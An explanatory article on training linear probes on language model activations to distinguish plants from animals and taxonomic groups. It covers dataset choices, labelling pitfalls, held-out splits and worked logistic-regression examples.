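# Probing language models for the difference between plants and animals and for taxonomic group

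## Background: hidden activations, probes and the classification of living things

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To get from the input text to these probabilities, it computes many long lists of numbers. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers to find out what they encode. A logistic probe can sort the names of organisms into plants and animals, and a multinomial probe can sort them into taxonomic groups such as mammals, birds, fish or flowering plants.

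Few published studies run exactly these two probes. Most of the evidence comes from related work on "is a" relations among many kinds of entity, broad word categories, animacy (the graded property of being alive, sentient and able to act), and sometimes grammar. Results about grammar, such as verb endings, may not carry over to the classification of living things.

### From a sentence to a hidden activation

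A language model first splits text, such as the unfinished sentence "The oak beside the barn has lost its", into tokens, the units it processes. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into several. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the example of "linguistics", which OpenAI's GPT-3 splits into "ling", "u" and "istics". Among names of organisms, "oak" is probably a single token, and "Quercus robur" is several.

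Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same for every token in a given model. At this stage the vector comes from a lookup table, so "oak" starts with the same numbers in every sentence. The vectors next pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the small research model Pythia 160M and 96 in GPT-3. A layer does two things. Its attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which leaves out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ computes

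$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition. The vector at layer 8 is therefore the original lookup vector plus everything that eight layers have added to it. This running sum is the residual stream.

A hidden activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. If the oak sentence has eight tokens, one per word, a model with 16 layers produces 128 hidden activations. A probe that distinguishes plants from animals might read only one of these, such as the activation for "oak" at layer 8.

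It matters which token's activation the probe reads, because in most current language models each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. At "oak", the model has processed only "The oak". The barn and the lost leaves come later and cannot affect that activation, so from the input up to that point, "oak" could still refer to timber.

At the last token, "its", the model has to predict what follows. For every token *v* in its vocabulary it stores an unembedding vector $w_v$, and it scores the token by multiplying this vector with the final activation, number by number, and adding up the products:

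$$\text{score}_v = h \cdot w_v .$$

A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A competent model gives "leaves" a high probability here and "fur" a very low one. During training, a procedure compares such predictions with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error in the same context. The model isn't given a list of plants, and it learns whatever it encodes about the difference between an oak and a fox because that difference helps to predict text.

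Unembedding vectors and hidden activations are easy to confuse because both are vectors attached to words and both carry information about categories. The unembedding vector of "oak" is fixed after training, whereas the hidden activation depends on the preceding words. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the unembedding vectors of Pythia models and recovered broad dictionary categories, including nouns for animals. This finding concerns the models' stored vocabulary and does not show what a model computes when it processes "oak" in a sentence.

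### What a probe is

Current models answer correctly when asked whether an oak is a plant. That answer is evidence about the output, and it can mislead in either direction about whether the activations separate plants from animals. He and colleagues give an example from grammar. Early in its training, the model Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with the incorrect "is". When they scored the same hidden activation with the unembedding vectors from the end of training, "are" scored higher than "is". The activation already carried the information that the subject was plural, but the early unembedding vectors did not turn it into the correct output.

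A probe is a classifier that predicts a label directly from a model's activation. To build one for plants and animals, a researcher runs a few hundred organism names through the model, saves the activation at a chosen token and layer for each name, and labels it "plant" or "animal". The researcher then trains the classifier on these examples and measures its accuracy on names that were not used in training.

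The model's parameters stay frozen while the classifier is trained. If they changed too, training would push plants and animals apart in the activations, and the classifier's score would mostly measure the new training rather than the original model. The practice of fitting a separate linear classifier to every layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system.

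Training and test examples have to be kept separate because activations are long, often thousands of numbers, and lists of organisms are short. With 500 names and 2,000 numbers per name, a linear classifier can almost always fit *any* assignment of the two labels, even a random one, so perfect accuracy on the training names is not evidence that the activations distinguish plants from animals. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe that can fit random labels gives meaningless measurements. Researchers therefore train the probe on some organisms and report its accuracy on others. Testing it on new sentences about an oak it was trained on would be a weak test, since it could have memorised the activation for "oak".

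Most researchers also keep the probe linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the totals (the formulas are given with the logistic and multinomial probes). This is a severe restriction, but without some restriction the question becomes trivial. Even before the first layer, the vector for the token "oak" identifies the word, and the word's identity settles that it is a plant, so a sufficiently elaborate classifier could act as a dictionary.

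Information can become more or less accessible from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion printed out as raw bytes. The bytes contain the image, but a person reading them could not quickly tell that it shows a lion. If a linear probe trained on some species also works on others, the model represents organisms in a form where one weighted sum of the activations is enough to tell plants from animals. Information of this kind is called linearly decodable.

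Millière reports the opposing argument that more complex probes, with proper controls, better estimate the total information the activations hold about a property. One can also train both simple and complex probes and compare them, as *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does for word forms such as "walk" and "walked". It fits a linear classifier and a small neural network at each layer to see whether a property needs the more flexible one. Barez and colleagues recommend starting with simple probes. That seems right for organisms, because if only the complex probe succeeds, it is hard to rule out that the probe computed the category itself from scattered cues.

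### Ranks and hypernyms

Probes need labels, and two existing systems supply them for living things. Biologists arrange organisms in nested groups at named ranks. The main ranks run from kingdom down to species, and many schemes add a broader rank, the domain, above kingdom. The red fox and the English oak are classified as follows, though botanists disagree about the upper groups for plants.

| Rank | Red fox | English oak |
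|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | Animalia | Plantae |
| Phylum (division in botany) | Chordata | Tracheophyta |
| Class | Mammalia | Magnoliopsida |
| Order | Carnivora | Fagales |
| Family | Canidae | Fagaceae |
| Genus | *Vulpes* | *Quercus* |
| Species | *Vulpes vulpes* | *Quercus robur* |

Modern taxonomists try to make these groups follow common descent, but everyday words often don't follow it. "Fish" leaves out the land vertebrates that descend from fish, and "tree" covers oaks and pines, which belong to very different branches of the plant kingdom. A language model learns mostly from text that uses the everyday words, so it is useful to have a second set of labels that records how English speakers classify things.

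WordNet is a lexical database begun at Princeton in 1985. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes its basic unit as a set of synonyms that stands for one concept. Links connect each set to more general sets, called its hypernyms. For example, "bird" is a hypernym of "owl", and "animal" is a hypernym of both. Princeton has stopped developing WordNet, but a community successor, Open English Wordnet (2025), still publishes new editions.

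In WordNet, the hypernyms of the oak tree run from tree through woody plant, vascular plant and plant to organism, and then up to "entity", the top of the noun hierarchy. World of Taxonomy's *oak* page, part of a third-party WordNet browser, lists the tree at level 11. The tree is the second noun sense of "oak", after the wood. Anyone who takes labels from WordNet therefore has to choose a sense and check that the sentence given to the model uses the word in that sense.

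Two other features of WordNet affect probing. A concept can have several hypernyms, so WordNet is a graph rather than a strict tree. A dog, for example, is both a canine and a domestic animal. WordNet's levels also do not match biological ranks. There are six concepts between "dog" and "animal" but only three between "oak" and "plant". The concept three steps above "dog" is "placental mammal", while the one three steps above "oak" is "vascular plant", which also includes ferns and pines. A probe trained on categories three levels up would therefore make much coarser distinctions among plants than among animals.

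### Why living things make a good test

Many properties that researchers probe for are matters of judgement, such as whether a sentence is toxic or a review is positive, so the labels depend on who assigns them. Taxonomic labels are rarely disputed. Taxonomists settled long ago that a bat is a mammal, for example, using anatomical and later genetic evidence. However, a model's training text must contain "bats are mammals" many thousands of times, which makes a high probe score harder to interpret.

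The range of difficulty is also unusually wide. Telling plants from animals is a choice between two huge groups, while lower levels have many more groups to choose from. The organism hierarchy in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) has 6 entries directly under the root, 87 at the next depth and 461 below that. A researcher can save one activation for each organism and use it to test classification at several levels, from kingdom down to family, while keeping the model, sentence and layer the same.

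Nested categories allow a test that flat ones do not. If a model encodes "mammal" as a group, an animal outside the training list should still be assigned to the right higher-level group. *TaxoSAE* (2026) tests this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features. The autoencoder was supervised at each level of a small taxonomy of animals, with 18 animals at the lowest level. On questions about 24 other animals, such as pig and lion, which had no features of their own, it picked the right intermediate group, such as "mammal", out of six 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing.

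Well before large language models existed, cognitive scientists chose the same subject for similar reasons and trained small networks on facts about plants and animals.

### Three claims that a high score can suggest

Suppose a probe sorts organisms it was not trained on into plants and animals with 98 per cent accuracy. People draw at least three conclusions from such a result, and each requires different evidence.

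The weakest claim is that the information can be decoded. This means, for example, that a probe trained on other organisms labels the oak's activation "plant". Accuracy on unseen organisms tests this claim directly, provided that the probe is detecting the category itself and not something correlated with it, such as how common the word is.

A stronger conclusion is that the activations are organised as a taxonomy. Separate probes for "animal", "bird" and "mammal" could all succeed even if they were unrelated to one another. In a taxonomy the groups must fit together, so the oak should lie closer to the beech than to the pine, and closer to the pine than to the fox. Sakata and colleagues' linear method, applied to Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B, correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but placed it among the fish at the level above. Showing that activations form a taxonomy therefore requires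 testing the whole arrangement. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) added invented taxonomic text to a model's training, grouped the resulting activations by similarity alone, and compared the tree this produced with the one in the text. For the model OLMo 2 1B the two trees matched perfectly, and the activations had no such tree before the added training.

The last claim is that the model uses the information. A vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe will still find it. Researchers test for use by intervening, which means changing the activation during a run and checking whether the output changes. In the oak sentence, they would move the activation at "oak" from the plant side to the animal side and check whether "fur" becomes more likely relative to "leaves" as the next word.

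Sakata and colleagues measured both decoding and use on the same organisms, and the two can differ greatly. In the model Qwen3 14B, their method recovered the correct parent group from the activation 80 per cent of the time. When they edited the activation to point to a different parent, the model came to favour the new parent over the old one in only 12 per cent of cases. This does not prove that the model doesn't use the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere or read it in a way that the edit missed. But a probe alone would have measured only the decoding accuracy, which does not predict how often the edit works.

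## Choosing the organisms, the labels and the activation to read

Before training a probe, a researcher has to choose the organisms, their labels, the text around each name, the token to read, and the split between training and test examples. Each choice affects what a high score means.

### The list of organisms

An existing catalogue is the easiest source of organisms, but catalogues cover some groups much more than others. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) used 21,955 species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) reassessed for its list of threatened species in 2022 and 2023. They comprise 10,575 vertebrates, 9,800 plants, 1,353 invertebrates, 224 fungi and 3 chromists, a group that includes the brown seaweeds.

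Leaving aside the fungi and chromists, these species are fairly evenly split between animals (55 per cent) and plants (45 per cent), but almost nine in ten of the animals are vertebrates. A logistic probe that had learned only to recognise vertebrates, and called every insect and snail a plant, would still classify 94 per cent of the species correctly. The average of its accuracy on plants and its accuracy on animals would also be 94 per cent, so averaging wouldn't reveal the problem. The researcher has to measure accuracy on each subgroup separately, or sample similar numbers from each.

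A dataset that is balanced at one taxonomic level can also be unbalanced at another. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Bio-VQA, a benchmark for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The benchmark uses 10,000 photographs from each of ten groups of organisms. Five of the groups are vertebrates, so half of the photographs show members of the phylum Chordata. Answering "Chordata" every time scores 50 per cent on questions about the phylum, and three of the 18 models scored lower.

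The average model scored 72.5 per cent at phylum and 54.5 per cent at class, but phylum is also easier to guess blindly. The models covered 45 per cent of the distance from a blind guess to a perfect score at phylum, and 49 per cent at class. A multinomial probe needs the same correction, because its accuracy means little without the share of examples in the largest category.

### Mushrooms, coral and crocodiles

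For an oak or a fox, the everyday label and the scientific one agree. They come apart for a fair number of familiar organisms.

| Organism | Everyday label | Scientific classification |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Often a plant or a vegetable | A fungus, in a kingdom closer to animals than to plants |
| Kelp | Plant | A brown alga, outside the plant kingdom |
| Sea lettuce | Plant | A green alga, which only broader definitions of the plant kingdom include |
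| Coral | Animal, though people often take it for a plant or a rock | Animal |
| Sponge | A household object or a sea creature | Animal |
| Salmon | Fish | A bony fish, more closely related to humans than to sharks |
| Crocodile | Reptile | An archosaur, more closely related to birds than to lizards |

If a researcher labels mushrooms as plants, training pushes the probe towards features that mushrooms and oaks share, such as growing in one place or appearing in texts about woodland. The probe then tests something closer to "living thing that isn't an animal". It seems better to leave fungi and seaweeds out of both classes, or to give them a class of their own. Uryu likewise counted fungi and chromists separately. A researcher can still run the trained probe on mushrooms, but a two-class probe assigns every input to one class or the other, even non-living things, so a "plant" result is weak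 evidence that the model treats mushrooms as plants.

Corals and sponges are more useful, because biologists agree that they are animals even though they look like plants. Adults stay in one place, and many corals branch. If a probe trained on foxes, owls, oaks and ferns classifies corals and sponges as plants, it has probably learned to detect movement or animacy instead of membership of the animal kingdom. The Venus flytrap allows a similar test, because it is a plant that moves and catches prey.

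"Reptile" and "fish" are paraphyletic groups, meaning that each leaves out some descendants of its members' common ancestor. Bio-VQA uses the backbone taxonomy of the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), which has no single unit for fish, so Rayeed and colleagues had to assemble the group from six classes. The same taxonomy splits the old class Reptilia into four: lizards and snakes, turtles, crocodilians, and the tuatara of New Zealand.

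Birds descend from dinosaurs, so by ancestry they are reptiles. A multinomial probe gives each organism exactly one label, so it cannot have both a bird class and a reptile class that includes birds. The researcher can keep the everyday classes of birds and reptiles, which tests whether the model separates animals the way English speakers do. Another option is to group the animals by ancestry, with crocodiles and birds together as archosaurs and lizards and snakes in another class. Success with the ancestry classes would be more surprising, because general texts usually mention crocodiles alongside lizards. The activations do not depend on the labels, so the researcher can train both probes on the same saved activations and compare them.

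If the examples of chordates include many birds, a probe for chordates can do well by recognising birds. *Beyond Individual Facts* (2024), a study of where GPT models hold knowledge about categories, dealt with this overlap by removing the smaller group from the larger one. It built categories at eight ranks, from the American crow up to the domain, and excluded birds from its chordate category. Researchers could use the same rule to check that a probe for a broad group doesn't depend on one well-known part of it.

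### Labels that lag behind revisions

Taxonomists keep revising their groups, and models learn from text written before and after those revisions. Rayeed and colleagues therefore scored every answer twice, first accepting only the current name and then also accepting older names for the same group. Accepting older names raised accuracy at class rank from 57.8 to 65.8 per cent, averaged over the 18 vision-language models and two versions of a specialist image classifier. Accuracy on reptiles across all ranks rose by ten points. The current list does not accept "Reptilia" as the class of a snake, although most textbooks do. Accuracy at phylum rank rose by four points, largely because the taxonomy had moved flowering plants from Magnoliophyta to Tracheophyta. The gain at every other rank was below one point.

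These are answers about photographs, and a probe would behave differently. A probe treats a label only as a class number, so renaming a group makes no difference, but changing its membership does. For example, splitting the reptiles into four classes requires the activations to separate turtles from lizards, which the old label didn't require.

Taxonomic revisions can also affect the names used as input. The green treefrog was *Hyla cinerea* until 2016 and is now *Dryophytes cinereus*. The old name probably appears more often in a model's training data, so a researcher who uses current Latin names may get weaker activations for some species because taxonomists moved those species to another genus.

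### Choosing the names

Many names of organisms have other meanings. "Crane" is also a machine, "turkey" is also a country and a meat, and "orange" is a colour and a fruit as well as a tree. After neutral text such as "She wrote about the", the activation at "crane" may reflect both the bird and the machine, so an error by the probe would reveal little about taxonomy.

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that the models it tested, including Llama 3.3 70B, did worst at recognising and answering questions about Arabic place names that formed a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word. This result is for place names, but common English names for plants and animals are also often short, frequent words with several meanings. Plants may well have more of these names, such as "rose", "olive", "mint" and "sage", which are also colours or foods.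 If one class has more ambiguous names, a probe can partly succeed by detecting the ambiguity.

Adding words to clarify an ambiguous name tends to reveal the label. "Orange tree" contains "tree", which identifies it as a plant, and "the wading bird called the crane" includes the category "bird". The simplest remedy is to leave ambiguous names out of the probe's training data and use them as a separate test.

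Latin names avoid most of these double meanings, but they are rarer in ordinary text, usually take several tokens, and have spellings that can hint at the group, which is a problem for the control experiments. Using common names for animals and Latin names for plants would be a mistake, since the probe could then learn to tell English from Latin. Common names from a catalogue also need checking by hand or against another source. In the collection behind Bio-VQA, Rayeed and colleagues found the Scots pine under its Swedish name, "tall", which a model would read as an adjective in an English sentence.

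Some organisms' names contain the names of other organisms. The specialist classifier that Rayeed and colleagues used for comparison labelled a photograph of *Pinus strobus*, a pine, as the white pine barkminer moth. Names such as "tiger lily", "spider plant" and "sea cucumber" create the same problem in text, where the choice of which token to probe matters a great deal.

### Reading a name of several tokens

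Researchers usually read the activation at the last token of an organism's name, mainly because the model hasn't processed the whole name before then. At "tiger" in "tiger lily", for example, the only part of the name it has processed is an animal word. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) adds an empirical reason, citing several earlier studies in which information about an entity was concentrated at the last token of its name.

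The earlier tokens of a name affect the activation at its last token only after some computation. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced this in Llama 2 7B with words split into two tokens. It copied activations at the second token from a run on one word into a run on another, one layer and component at a time, and measured how far the second run's internal result moved towards the first run's. Copying had no effect before layer 1, because the activation at the second token did not yet hold any information about the first token. Copying the output of layer 1's attention module closed 50.8 per cent of the gap between the two results for split words, compared with 6.2 per cent for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". A probe that reads the last token of "sea cucumber" before this point therefore gets information only about "cucumber".

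The alternative to reading only the last token is pooling, which usually means averaging the activations of all the tokens in the name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) regenerated names more often from the average than from the last token alone, so the last token doesn't generally preserve the whole name. For sentences, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found similar patterns with both approaches but a weaker signal in the last token.

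Neither result settles whether the last token or the average is better for taxonomy. A probe for plants and animals doesn't need the exact wording of a name, and an activation that preserves it better may only make memorising easier. Averaging also includes the activation at "tiger" in "tiger lily", which could mislead the probe. The last token seems the better default, with the average as a check. If the two give very different results, the names that cause the difference are worth examining.

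Later words cannot affect the activation at a name, so in "The crane spread its wings" the activation at "crane" cannot reflect the word "wings", which suggests that the crane is a bird. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* avoids this problem by giving the model the whole sentence twice and reading the name at its second appearance. This helps with ambiguous names, but because "wings" now affects the activation, a probe for taxonomic group may detect the wings rather than anything the model knows about cranes.

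### Prompts that ask for the category

The text before the name can change the result even more directly. If the prompt is "Decide whether each organism is a plant or an animal: oak", the model processes the instruction before it reaches "oak", and may work out the category there because the task requires it. High probe accuracy would then show that the model can compute the category on request, but not whether it encodes the category when it processes a passage about an oak in a novel.

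A question placed after the name cannot affect the activation at the name, only the activations that follow, including the one at the end of the question, where some studies take their reading. *TaxoSAE*, for example, trains its model further on the relevant facts and groups, then reads the activation at the last token of questions such as how long a cow typically lives. The model is about to answer at that point, so the activation reflects the information it has assembled for the reply.

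Sakata and colleagues also use prompts that state the task. Their main prompt tells the model to choose the best higher-level label and gives five solved examples before the organism's name. They repeated the experiments with a plainer prompt, which has five lines of the form "X is a Y" followed by the new name. For organisms, switching prompts changed the accuracy of their linear method by three to eight points, raising it in two models and lowering it in the other two. This suggests that the results don't depend heavily on the prompt's wording. But both prompts establish the "is a" relation before the name appears, so we can't tell from this comparison how much accuracy would fall in a sentence without that cue.

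A neutral opening such as "She wrote about the" is the right choice for testing what a model encodes by default, with the same set of openings used for every organism. "She watered the" is unsuitable because it makes a plant likely before the model reads the name. Running the category prompt as well takes little extra work, and the difference in accuracy would estimate how much asking for the category contributes.

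### Random splits and held-out branches

All of an organism's names must be in the same set, either training or test. If "English oak" is in the training set and *Quercus robur* is in the test set, the probe has already been trained on that species. *TaxoSAE* deliberately split names this way, training on "bat" and testing on "flittermouse", an old word for the same animal. This is a good test of whether a result holds for synonyms, but it doesn't test new organisms.

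A random split of species is stricter, but close relatives still end up in both the training and test sets. If the list has 30 kinds of oak and four-fifths of the rows are used for training, about 24 of the oaks will be in the training set. The probe can classify the remaining six by their resemblance to those 24, even if it has found nothing that oaks share with mosses.

Holding out whole taxonomic branches prevents a probe from passing the test by learning a category narrower than "animal" or "plant". For example, the researcher removes every insect and conifer from the training set and tests the probe on them. To pass, the probe must rely on features of the activations that insects share with the training animals and conifers share with the other plants. With the IUCN species, a probe that had learned only "vertebrate" would fail on held-out invertebrates.

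A multinomial probe needs more care, since it can only output classes it was trained on. One can leave all the bats out of training and test whether the probe still classifies them as mammals, but one cannot do the same with all the mammals, because "mammal" would no longer be among the possible answers. Sakata and colleagues faced this problem when they split each hierarchy near the root and tested on groups absent from training. Their method can derive a direction for a new group from the model's activations for the group's name. The ordinary linear classifier they compared it with, a support vector machine, could not, so they let it train on part of the test data. It still placed only 54 per cent of organisms correctly in Llama 3.1 8B, against 72 per cent for their method.

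If a probe fails on a held-out branch, it may have learned something too narrow, or the model may encode "animal" differently for insects than for vertebrates. Either way, the random split made the result look more general than it was. Success on one branch is also weaker evidence than the number of species suggests. A thousand beetles have similar names and appear in similar texts, so the probe will tend to get them all right or all wrong. Repeating the procedure with many branches and reporting the spread of results is more informative.

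### Organisms the model does not know

A model that has never learned what a caecilian (a limbless amphibian) is can hardly encode its group, just as the models in *Latent Taxonomies* could not encode the invented groups before training on them. Many researchers therefore test the model first and drop the organisms it gets wrong. Sakata and colleagues kept only the organisms whose parent group the model picked correctly in a multiple-choice question. This left 354 to 389 of the 461 organisms at the lowest level, depending on the model.

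This filter excludes errors that reflect gaps in knowledge, which helps when the researcher wants to study how the model represents what it does know. But it selects the cases where a probe is most likely to succeed, so the accuracy no longer describes organisms in general. It also gives each model a different test set, unless the researcher keeps only the organisms that all the models know. Unknown organisms can still pass, because a random guess among five options is right one time in five.

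The question format also makes a large difference. In Bio-VQA, the models chose the right common name from four options 64.5 per cent of the time, but produced it unaided only 3.9 per cent of the time. A researcher who kept only the organisms that models could name unaided would discard nearly all of them.

A model can get a taxonomy task wrong and still represent much of the taxonomic structure. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) left its experiment on the class, order and family of 26 animals out of the main results because Gemma 2 2B made mistakes on the task. Yet a tree built from the overlap between the internal features that mattered for each animal was very accurate at the level of class, with notable errors only at order and family. Dropping every animal with a wrong answer would have hidden this. It seems better to keep all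 the organisms, record the model's answer for each, and report the probe's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers.

In August 2025, Uryu gave each species name to five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) and asked them to write out its classification from kingdom to family, then pick the correct one from a set of options. The wrong options came from related groups in one version and were random in the other. Accuracy was 91.8 per cent with related options, 98.0 per cent with random ones and 94.9 per cent overall, with half credit for some partly correct answers. The same models identified a species' conservation status only 27.2 per cent of the time.

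Vertebrates scored 95.6 per cent and plants 95.1, while invertebrates scored 89.1 and fungi 87.5, so the error rate for invertebrates was about two and a half times that for vertebrates. Uryu attributes such gaps to how unevenly scientists have documented different groups. That is plausible for fungi and invertebrates, but it doesn't fit the vertebrate results well. Amphibians scored highest (97.1 per cent) and birds, which people have written about far more, scored lowest (93.9). Perhaps birds are harder because so many of their families are similar.

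These figures all concern answers, and Uryu did not examine activations, but they still provide a baseline for a probe. If a probe does several points worse on beetles and snails than on mammals, the model's patchier knowledge of invertebrates could fully explain the gap. The researcher would need the model's own answers for the same species to check this.

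## How the logistic and multinomial probes work

Logistic and multinomial probes turn the hidden activation for an organism's name into probabilities. They are standard statistical methods, much older than language models. The arithmetic is easy to work through by hand if the activation has two numbers instead of thousands.

### The logistic probe

Let *h* be a hidden activation with *d* numbers. The probe has one weight for each number, which together form the vector *w*, and one additional number *b*, the bias. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and the bias, and converts the total into a probability:

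$$z = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p(\text{plant}) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

The sigmoid function σ turns a score of 0 into 0.5, large positive scores into values near 1, and large negative scores into values near 0. The probability of "animal" is 1 minus the probability of "plant".

Suppose *d* is 2 and training has produced *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0.5. If the activation for an oak is (1.0, 0.5), its score is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88.

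| Organism | Activation | Score *z* | p(plant) | Classified as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.0 | 0.88 | Plant |
| Wolf | (−0.8, 1.1) | −2.2 | 0.10 | Animal |
| Sea anemone | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.3 | 0.57 | Plant |

The sea anemone is an animal related to corals, so classifying it as a plant is an error, even though it spends most of its life attached to one spot.

The classification changes where the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5. In this example, those points form the line h₂ = 2h₁ + 0.5, called the decision boundary. With three numbers per activation the boundary would be a plane, and with 4,096 it is a hyperplane, the equivalent flat surface in more dimensions. The vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary, and an activation's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of *w*, which here is √5, or about 2.24. The oak is on the plant side, 0.89 units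 from the boundary, and the sea anemone is on the same side but only 0.13 units from it. Moving an activation parallel to the boundary doesn't change its score, so differences between organisms affect the probe's output only through their positions along *w*.

An error this close to the boundary can come from the bias alone. With *b* = 0 and the same weights, the probe's probability that the sea anemone is a plant falls to 0.45, and the oak and the wolf are still classified correctly.

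### Fitting the weights

To find *w* and *b*, the researcher minimises the cross-entropy loss over the *n* training organisms. With *y* = 1 for a plant and *y* = 0 for an animal, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big].$$

Each organism adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives its correct label. The oak adds 0.13, the wolf 0.11 and the sea anemone 0.85, so the sea anemone, the only one the probe misclassifies, accounts for almost four-fifths of the total. Training lowers the loss by adjusting *w* and *b* in small steps. Because the loss is convex, this search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

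Logistic regression has no finite best fit when some boundary completely separates the two classes in the training data, as *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) explains. If the training set is just the oak and the wolf, doubling *w* and *b* leaves the boundary where it was but moves the oak's probability from 0.88 to 0.98 and the wolf's from 0.10 to 0.01. The average loss falls from 0.12 to 0.02, and each further doubling lowers it again. Such a boundary usually exists when the activations have thousands of numbers and the list has a few hundred organisms.

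The usual solution is an L2 penalty, which adds a cost for large weights:

$$L_\lambda = L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

Here ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the researcher chooses the penalty strength λ. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.25 for the weights (2, −1) and 1.0 for the doubled weights (4, −2). Doubling lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.10, so it now raises the total loss.

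In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used essentially this formula to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They chose the penalty by its results on a validation set, separate from both the training and the test data. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes on six language models for six properties of text, such as sentiment and sarcasm. Tuning the penalty for each probe raised accuracy at the best layer by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with a fixed penalty.

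The penalty also limits how much the probe relies on chance patterns. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked this out for regression probes, which predict a quantity instead of a class. They broke the activations down into uncorrelated directions and found the weight that the probe gives to each one:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance along the direction} + \lambda/n}.$$

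In any finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has a small covariance with the target. Without a penalty, the probe divides that covariance by the variance alone, so a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight. When Emneby and colleagues predicted people's birth years from activations in Llama 2 7B, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on held-out data. With a strong penalty, it rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. They did not extend the theory to logistic probes, but a similar risk applies to them, because some direction of tiny variance will happen to line up with the labels of a few hundred organisms.

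Before fitting, researchers usually standardise each of an activation's *d* numbers by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the penalty would fall more heavily on numbers that vary little between organisms, because they need larger weights to have the same effect. The same λ would also have different effects in different models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report that the average variance of an activation's numbers within a class was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Gao and colleagues compute the means and standard deviations from the training data only, so that no information about the test examples reaches the probe. After fitting, dividing each weight by the corresponding standard deviation converts the direction back to the model's own units.

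### The fitted direction and the difference between class means

A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations of all the plants, average those of all the animals, and subtract one average from the other. The result often differs from the logistic probe's direction, and the two-dimensional example shows why.

Suppose the plants average (0.75, 0.5) and the animals (−0.75, 0.5). The difference between the means is (1.5, 0), so plants and animals do not differ on average in h₂. Suppose also that within each class both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The best linear probe is then the one above, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = 0.5, and it gives h₂ a negative weight.

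The weight is useful because the two numbers rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the plant–animal distinction. If a wolf has an unusually high h₂, its h₁ is probably also higher than a typical animal's, which makes it look more like a plant. Subtracting h₂ cancels part of this shared variation. If both classes are normally distributed, the probe classifies 81 per cent of organisms correctly, compared with 77 per cent for a boundary based on the means alone. In general this direction is

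$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{plant}} - \mu_{\text{animal}}),$$

where the μ's are the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, which records how the numbers vary together. Statisticians call it the Fisher discriminant. With normally distributed classes that share the same covariance, and enough data, the logistic probe arrives at the same direction.

A large weight therefore doesn't show that plants and animals differ in that number. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found this mismatch in their logistic probes, which predicted whether an activation from a model's written reasoning could lead the model to the right answer. They used the class means instead of the probe weights to describe how their two classes differed.

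When there are fewer organisms than dimensions, the direction also depends on the penalty. As Sadeghi and Becker note, when the classes are separable and the penalty shrinks towards zero, a logistic probe approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. A very strong penalty instead makes the weights so small that their direction approaches the difference between the class means of the standardised activations. Two researchers who use the same organisms but different penalties can get similar accuracies from quite different directions.

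The fitted direction usually classifies better than the difference between class means. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the tuned logistic probe beat the difference between means by 4.0 points at the best layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues recovered the correct parent group 55 per cent of the time with the support vector machine and 40 per cent with class means as directions, averaged over organisms and four other hierarchies, though the support vector machine had seen part of the test data.

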